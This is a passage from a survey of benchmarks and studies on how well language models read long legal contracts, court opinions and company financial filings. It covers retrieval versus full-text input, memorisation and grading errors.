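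The scoring also counted fixed-size chunks as failures on 1,105 questions because the section was longer than a chunk, even though part of a section may be enough to answer. On the remaining questions, retrieval with fixed-size chunks found the right section 84.5% of the time. Singh and colleagues did not test answers, but they cite an earlier result on the same benchmark in which section chunks raised answer quality only from 0.722 to 0.739 out of 1. The evidence supports splitting statutes by section, but it doesn't show that doing so helps a model understand the law much better.

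### Whole agreements or an index

Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026), in *Inject or Navigate?*, compared search with giving the model every document in full. They work for Syntheia, which sells access to the kind of index they tested, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They are unusually open about the weaknesses of their test.

They used six legal documents with a total of 163,147 tokens, among them two fund agreements, a share purchase agreement and two amendments to loan agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 18 questions about these documents and two that the documents could not answer. It did so once with the full text and once with each of several selections:

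- **Embedding search.** One version passed on the passages most similar to the question. Another took the 40 most similar and used a second model to choose ten.
- **Index.** Sonnet first read an index of 98,562 tokens, with headings, short summaries and labels such as "contains a liability limit". It chose up to ten passages, and the system added the provisions they referred to. A second call answered from those passages alone.

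Claude Opus 4.7 then used a verified reference answer to compare each answer with the one from the full text. It judged each pair in both orders and declared a winner only if both verdicts agreed.

| Input | Tokens in the answering call | Judged equal to full text | Cost of 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 163,000 | – | $1.61 |
| Embedding search | 5,500 | 13 of 18 | $0.41 |
| Embedding search, reranked | 9,400 | 16 of 18 | $0.64 |
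| Index | 2,900 | 18 of 18 | $1.21 |

These figures do not measure accuracy, because two equally wrong answers also tie. In an earlier run, 11 of 15 questions were unanswerable because the researchers had included amendments without the original agreements. Both methods replied that the answer was not in the documents, and the judge recorded ties. The final questions avoid this problem, but the sample is so small that even with 18 ties out of 18, the true tie rate could be as low as 81%.

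The reranked search did worse on two questions that drew on several connected clauses. Hany and colleagues suspect that it missed some of these clauses, but they could not check because they had not marked the relevant passages.

The index greatly shortened the answering call, but the model still had to read the index itself for every question, which is 60% as long as the documents. Cost also depends on how often users return to the same documents. At the prices in the study, new input cost $3 per million tokens and stored input $0.30. If the documents have C tokens and the search passes on R, sending the stored documents is cheaper per question when

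0.30 × C < 3 × R, or C < 10 × R

With R = 9,400, the limit is 94,000 tokens. For a single 35,000-token contract, sending the whole text becomes cheaper after about seven questions. But the stored text expires after five minutes without use, so a lawyer who asks one question a day would not get the discount.

The results support the narrow claim that selected passages can be enough for lookup questions, such as one asking for a loan's new maturity date. The lawyer who reviewed the questions considered only a handful hard. No question was designed to require reconciling an amendment with its original agreement, so the benefit of following legal connections remains untested.

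### Testing exceptions with paired contracts

An evaluator could test whether a model notices exceptions to a general liability limit by making two copies of each contract, one with an exception and one without. CUAD would be a good starting point because its 41 clause types include clauses that leave a party's liability uncapped. The evaluator would ask the model which limit applies in each copy and give credit only if both answers are right. A model that always reports the general limit would then get no credit, even though half of its answers would be right.

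Suppose a test has 100 pairs of contracts, identical except that one copy in each pair contains an exception. A system answers correctly on 95 of the copies without the exception. On the copies with it, the search returns the exception in 70 cases, and the model applies it in 63 of those. If all the system's other answers are wrong, its overall accuracy is (95 + 63) / 200 = 79%, but it answers correctly on both copies in at most 63 pairs. Of the 37 failures on copies with the exception, 30 occur because the search missed it and 7 because the model didn't apply it.

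The same method works for amendments, which the evaluator can put in a separate file. A good result would be evidence that the system applies exceptions or amendments in contracts of this kind, which none of the tests above can show.

### Overruled precedents

Even a complete court opinion can mislead, because the decision that overruled it is in another document. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models could identify an overruled case from the later opinion. For each of 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, they gave the models the full text of the overruling decision, including dissents. The opinions ranged from 705 to 116,455 words. The median was 17,607 words, or about 22,000 to 29,000 tokens by Google's rule of thumb.

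The models had three tasks. In the open task, they had to name every case that the decision overruled. In the confirmation task, they had to say whether the later case overruled the earlier one, and the right answer was always "true". In the reversed task, they had to say whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible, so the right answer was always "false". They could also answer "unknown" in the last two tasks.

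| Model | Open | Confirmation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

Truncation probably explains little of this, because a typical opinion was far shorter than the 128,000 tokens that the paper lists for GPT-5. The longest opinion may have exceeded that length, and the paper doesn't state what happened to it.

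Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled cases more often than it confirmed them, although it was given the same court opinion for both tasks. In the confirmation task, it answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" 5 times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and "false" 55 times. Gemini's low score therefore reflects its tendency to answer "unknown" as well as its reading ability. Qwen3's scores are also a doubtful measure of reading ability, since it was among the top three models on LongBench v2 at the time. The required output format may have caused some of its failures.

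The confirmation task has no pairs in which a later case merely cites an earlier one, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can solve the reversed task from the dates alone. The open task is therefore the best evidence of reading. Its grading is strict, and a model that named only one of the two cases that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled got no credit.

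Even the open task does not separate reading from prior knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did not test the models without the documents, and they took their cases from a public list of overruled decisions that models may have seen in training. GPT-5 scored 82.5% on decisions from 1954 onwards, 53.8% on those from 1882 to 1953, and 35.3% on the 17 from before 1882. The researchers attribute this decline to unfamiliar language in old opinions, but models probably also have more knowledge of recent cases, which could produce the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell much less, from 74.7% to 64.7%.

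When asked about a 1914 decision, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a 1925 case that the opinion never mentions, so at least one answer did not come from the text. The two best models of mid-2025 named all the overruled cases in almost three-quarters of decisions when they had the opinion, but the study doesn't show how often they needed it. Replacing the overruled case's name with an invented one throughout the opinion would show how often models rely on the text.

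### Commercial research tools

Lawyers usually ask such questions through research products that search large collections of cases. In 2023 and 2024, vendors advertised that these products avoided invented answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* with over 200 preregistered questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly stated that a source supported it.

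LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Westlaw hallucinated on 33% of them, nearly twice the rate of the other two legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

On a trial question outside the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022.

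The vendors disputed the results. The first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool, and a Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360 that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for this kind of research (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), the company had refused the researchers' repeated requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The researchers added the Westlaw tool in the second version.

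Thomson Reuters then said its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", as Artificial Lawyer reported in *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The figures of 42% and 90% could both be correct, because Magesh and colleagues designed their questions to expose weaknesses, and everyday questions may be easier. LexisNexis replied in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it promised genuine linked citations, not perfect answers, but a genuine citation may still not support the answer.

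These rates are now out of date, and they measure whole products rather than how well a model reads. Later benchmarks examine the components of these systems more closely. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) pairs each question with a supporting passage and tests every combination of several search and language models. It attributes each error to search, reasoning or hallucination, and finds that search quality matters most and that failed searches cause most hallucinations. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tests research questions on Canadian case law, using 532 invented queries and 588 documents.

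Magesh and colleagues checked answers against the law itself, but they note that answers from contract-analysis tools should be checked against the text the tools receive. Outside testers can do this only if the vendor lets them see that text.

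## Annual reports and filings in finance

Listed companies have to publish their reports, so outside testers can check a model's answers without a vendor's help. But models may have been trained on these reports. In the United States, listed companies file an annual report called a 10-K and shorter quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Figures that depend on other pages

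A number in a financial table is hard to interpret without its headings, which may be on the previous page. For example, "4,210" means $4.21 billion only if the table is in millions. Without the headings, a model can copy the right digits and still give the wrong year or be off by a factor of a thousand. Units also differ between countries. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models for the 2022 revenue of Tata Consultancy Services, which reports in crores (tens of millions), and only 12 answered correctly.

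Companies also reuse much of the wording from their own earlier filings and from other companies' filings, so a search can easily return the wrong passage. *FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had to list the main risks facing the carmaker Zeekr. Its search ranked standard paragraphs about Chinese listing rules above those about Zeekr's dependence on sales in China.

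Calculating a financial ratio requires figures from several places in a report. Suppose an analyst with a company's 2025 report asks for its 2024 return on assets, which is net income divided by total assets. A summary table on page 40 gives the 2024 figures as first reported, but a footnote on page 170 corrects net income after an accounting error, and the next page corrects total assets.

| Shown text | Net income | Total assets | Return on assets |
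|---|---|---|---|
| Summary table | $90 million | $1,500 million | 6.0% |
| Summary table and page 170 | $60 million | $1,500 million | 4.0% |
| Summary table and both pages of the footnote | $60 million | $1,470 million | 4.1% |

Without the footnote, the model overstates the return by almost half, and its calculation and citation both look sound. The answer in the second row mixes old and new figures, but a grader that allows for rounding might accept it.

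In *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, Du and Tang (2025) measured how much the presentation of figures matters. They asked six models 432 questions about assets, net income and three ratios, and varied only what the models received from the filing. An answer counted as correct only if the model also cited support for every figure it needed, so a ratio required support for both of its parts.

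| Input | Average words | Questions with all figures in the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from keyword search | 1,686 | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| Passages from a search that keeps table rows and cells intact | 1,363 | 83.6% | 58.8% |
| All the filing's tagged figures | 5,373 | 100% | 94.2% |
| Only the needed facts, as text | 14 | 100% | 99.5% |
| The needed facts among other text from the filing | 1,678 | 100% | 99.8% |

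The tagged figures come from XBRL, a format that attaches the meaning, unit and period to every number.

Keyword search missed a needed figure for 17.6% of the questions, which explains at most a third of the 52-point gap between the first row and the fourth. Adding 1,600 words of other text didn't lower accuracy, so length doesn't explain the rest. Keeping the tables intact raised accuracy by 11.6 points, although it barely changed how often the needed figures were in the input. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from broken tables, in which the model can see a number but not what it refers to. An evaluator who checks only whether the right number is in the input will overestimate how often the model has the evidence it needs.

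### FinanceBench: the same questions with five inputs

Islam, Kannappan and colleagues wrote 10,231 questions about 40 American companies for *FINANCEBENCH* (2023). They tested models on 150 of the questions and graded every answer by hand. They gave GPT-4-Turbo, which had a 128,000-token context window, five different inputs.

| GPT-4-Turbo received | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
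| The question alone | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| Passages found by searching all 360 filings | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Passages found by searching the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| The filing itself | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The pages with the evidence | 85% | 15% | 0% |

The last row is the best estimate of the model's accuracy when it has the right pages. Accuracy was 35 points lower when the pages came from a search of the right filing, and another 31 points lower when the search also had to find the filing. If the model answered 85% of questions correctly with the evidence and 9% without it, the search found the evidence for about 54% of questions when it was limited to the right filing and about 13% when it wasn't. These are rough estimates, because a search often returns only part of the evidence.

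GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, an open model, both scored 19% when searching all the filings. GPT-4-Turbo mostly declined to answer when the search failed, whereas Llama 2 gave wrong answers to 70% of the questions. An analyst would much prefer the GPT-4-Turbo system.

The model scored only 6 points lower with the filing itself than with the evidence pages. Islam and colleagues cut overlong filings to their first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens. According to *AgenticRAG* (2026), the filings in this sample average 143 pages and 116,715 tokens, so the cut probably affected many of them. Islam and colleagues disclose the limit and which end they cut, and partly justify the choice by noting that nearly all the questions concern the earlier parts of the documents. The 79% score is therefore a poor guide to questions about the last notes to the accounts.

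Those results also depend on putting the filing before the question. When the question came first, GPT-4-Turbo's score with the full filing fell from 79% to 25%, and Claude 2's fell from 76% to 37%. When the models were given only the evidence pages, the order made little difference. With the full filing, moving the question to the beginning lowered scores more than replacing the filing with search results did.

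Later papers sometimes report only one score from this study. Spörer, for example, writes that its best model reached only 19%, but that was the score for one way of searching.

### DocFinQA: short extracts put back into whole filings

The FinQA benchmark asks for calculations based on short extracts from company reports. *DocFinQA* (Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024) keeps 7,437 of FinQA's questions but replaces each extract with the whole filing it came from, which increases the average text length from 687 words to 123,453.

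They split the filings into overlapping chunks of about 500 tokens and compared several search programs. GPT-3.5 scored 67.5% when given the original extract and about 40% when given chunks from the best search program, which they had trained on these filings.

| Input for GPT-3.5 | Search found the marked chunk | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original extract | – | – | 67.5% |
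| Top chunk | 35% | 24% | 38.8% |
| Top three chunks | 55% | 37% | 40.2% |

The expected accuracy assumes that GPT-3.5 did as well with the marked chunk as with the extract, and answered every question wrong without that chunk. Missing evidence could easily explain the whole drop. With one chunk, the model did much better than expected, perhaps because filings repeat figures and an unmarked chunk often also contained the answer. The comparison is approximate because the search results and the accuracy figures come from different subsets of the questions.

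Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 200 filings of at least 100,000 tokens. It scored 47.5% with retrieval, compared with 23% when it extracted relevant information from each 100,000-token piece and answered from the extracts, and 20% when it revised a draft solution piece by piece. People without financial expertise scored 41%. Reddy and colleagues call the two weaker methods "retrieval-free", but in both GPT-4 read the filing piece by piece, so the scores don't show how it would have done with a whole filing in one input.

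By one estimate, questions about more than 40% of the documents in DocFinQA remain unanswerable with 128,000 tokens of text. *FinLCR*, a newer paper that presents a small model trained for financial reasoning, reports DocFinQA scores at that length of 47.3% for its model, 42.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31.0% for DeepSeek-R1. If the limit removed the evidence for 40% of the questions, a perfect reader could score only about 60%, and the small model would have answered almost four-fifths of the questions that could be answered.

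### Newer models on filings

Spörer's benchmark has 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world. For each question, every model received the same five 1,000-token chunks, so differences between models don't come from the search. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 88.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (86.7%) and the open model Kimi K2.6 (83.5%). All three scored above the human annotators (82.8%).

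But the models' scores leave out 575 questions for which the five chunks were insufficient, while the annotators had to find the evidence themselves. The Claude models answered 12–13% of the excluded questions correctly. Over all questions, Opus therefore scored about

0.81 × 88.4% + 0.19 × 12.5% = 74%

Opus made good use of the chunks it was given, but an analyst who relied on the whole system would get worse answers than the annotators gave. Across all 20 models, insufficient chunks accounted for 48.9% of the errors.

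Chi and colleagues used FinanceBench to test whether giving the model the whole report helps. A model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| System | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| Simple embedding search | 2.21 |
| Full 10-K in the input | 2.98 |
| Their own system, with several specialised searches | 3.32 |

Giving the model the full report worked much better than a simple search, as it had in 2023, but worse than an elaborate one. Chi and colleagues conclude that planned retrieval beats giving a model the whole document. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search systems ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 while the full-report run used what they call a frontier model, so the gap of 0.34 may partly reflect the difference between models. The zeros in their results table for the full-report method on four other datasets shouldn't count as failures, because the researchers appear not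 to have run those tests.

Only 64 of 143 answers from the full report (44.8%) counted as fully correct. In 2023, GPT-4-Turbo reached 79% with filings that were partly cut. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so its answers were probably graded more strictly. In the 2023 test, Islam and colleagues accepted valid answers that differed from the answer sheet.

Token counts can also complicate comparisons. On Vals AI's *CorpFin leaderboard*, an archived corporate finance test, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.2%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (71.8%) and Kimi K3 (71.6%). The two Claude models used about 133,000 tokens per test and Kimi K3 about 84,000. Newer Claude models split text into more tokens, which may explain much of the difference. However, readers can't tell from the token counts whether all the models received the same text.

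### Agents and the programs around them

Recent benchmarks let an agent find and read the filings itself. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) gives models 537 questions written by finance experts, along with web search and access to the SEC's database. The agent saves each document outside its context window and later retrieves the parts it needs. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, the document tool splits large filings into chunks. If a request exceeds the token limit, the agent receives an error message and can try again.

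OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in 2025, at 46.8%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 3.1%, partly because it tried to retrieve information from documents that did not exist. On the 2026 version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate and cost less than the top Claude runs.

*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tests more open-ended work, such as screening companies for an investment. The researchers consider older tests, which involve finding figures in filings, to be largely saturated. Their benchmark has 220 tasks with an average of 52 criteria each, and the score is the share of criteria an answer meets. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2% and Kimi K3 scored 46.4% using the same open-source tools. A system built by the researchers' company, Samaya AI, scored 56.0%. Samaya has a commercial interest in this result, though it has published the tasks and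 the grading code. The benchmark measures research skills as well as reading, so an unmet criterion may mean the agent never looked for the right filing.

A long-document test can also become a test of the software around the model, even if people still describe it as a test of the model. In 2023, LlamaIndex's *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task* hid a sentence about a man's favourite snack at 11 positions in Uber's 2021 annual report. The report has 291,129 tokens, more than twice GPT-4-Turbo's window, so LlamaIndex's software split it and combined the model's answers. GPT-4-Turbo found the snack at 8 positions with one method of combining answers and at 2 with another. At two positions, the first method returned "Repeat the original answer", which was apparently an instruction for combining answers rather than an answer. A chart might label these results "GPT-4-Turbo",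 but above 128,000 tokens it would show how well the software worked with that model.

Whether a model answers a question can depend on the service used to reach it. Moonshot's own interface rejected 20 of Spörer's questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", including six about Nintendo. The model answered all 20 when Spörer sent them through another company's service.

### Figures the model may already know

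Well-known companies' revenues and profits also appear in news articles and databases, so a model may remember them even if its training data did not include the report. Without documents, GPT-4-Turbo answered 9% of FinanceBench questions correctly, but this probably underestimates what it remembered, because it declined to answer 88% of them. A model that declines to answer without a document may still rely on memory when given one.

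Spörer tested whether models were answering from memory by comparing questions with sufficient and insufficient chunks. Average accuracy was 77.9% when the chunks were sufficient and 12.0% when they weren't, and he argues that it would not have dropped so far if the models had memorised the answers. This is good evidence that the models didn't simply recite most of the answers. But a model answering from the text may leave out a figure it has memorised, so the drop can't show how often memory helped when the chunks were sufficient.

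He also found that accuracy did not fall for more recent reports. It was 76.8% for 2021, 77.4% for 2022 and 81.0% for 2023. However, most of the models are newer than all of these reports, so any of the reports could have been in their training data.

Recent filings are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but only until newer models are trained. The experts who wrote the questions for Bigeard and colleagues focused on documents from 2024 onwards, because most models' training data ended earlier. That was reasonable for the models of early 2025, but current models have probably seen many of these documents. To keep testing on unseen filings, evaluators have to write new questions for each generation of models.

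Du and Tang instead replaced the values behind 99 questions and recalculated the answers. They then added the original values as decoys, for example by labelling them as figures for an earlier period. The models gave the new answer with proper support 99.7% of the time without the decoys and 99.5% with them, an almost perfect follow rate. When the models received no text, they always declined to answer.

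This shows that six recent models use the figures they are given when the figures are short and clearly labelled. It doesn't show what they do with a broken table in a long filing, where a remembered figure might be easier to produce than the one in the table. Testing that would require changing the whole report consistently.

Memory can also distort tests of whether models can find mistakes. *FinVerBench* (2026) plants errors in financial statements, but a model that remembers the original figures could notice a changed one without checking whether the statement adds up. The paper acknowledges that separating memory from reasoning would require invented companies or filings newer than the training data.

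### Right answers marked wrong

In the return-on-assets example, an evaluator might have taken the reference answer of 6.0% from the company's 2024 report. A model that reads the 2025 report, including the footnote, would then be marked wrong for giving the restated figure of 4.1%, while a model that remembers 6.0% from training would be marked correct. If a benchmark contains enough restated figures, it could reward memory over reading.

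The question therefore has to specify the version, such as "as originally reported" or "as restated in the 2025 report". Zhang and colleagues give every task a date, and their criteria reflect what was known by that date. Evaluators could also list both values on the answer sheet and record which one the model gave, since that shows which document it probably used.

Definitions cause similar problems. Spörer asked for Unilever's business segments in 2021, and only 2 of 20 models were marked correct. The answer sheet listed five areas in which the company planned to grow, such as skin care and plant-based foods. But the text given to the models also contained Unilever's three reporting segments, which many analysts would think the question was asking for. Spörer attributes the errors to models confusing two ways of dividing the company, but the question's ambiguity may have contributed just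 as much.

To catch such mistakes, he ran some of the models before the main test and reviewed every answer that the judge had marked wrong. He then corrected 67 incomplete entries on the answer sheet and 15 that the reports did not support. Other evaluators should do the same and also review a sample of the answers marked right. Otherwise they will miss entries where the answer sheet and the model's answer contain the same mistake, and their corrections will tend to raise scores.
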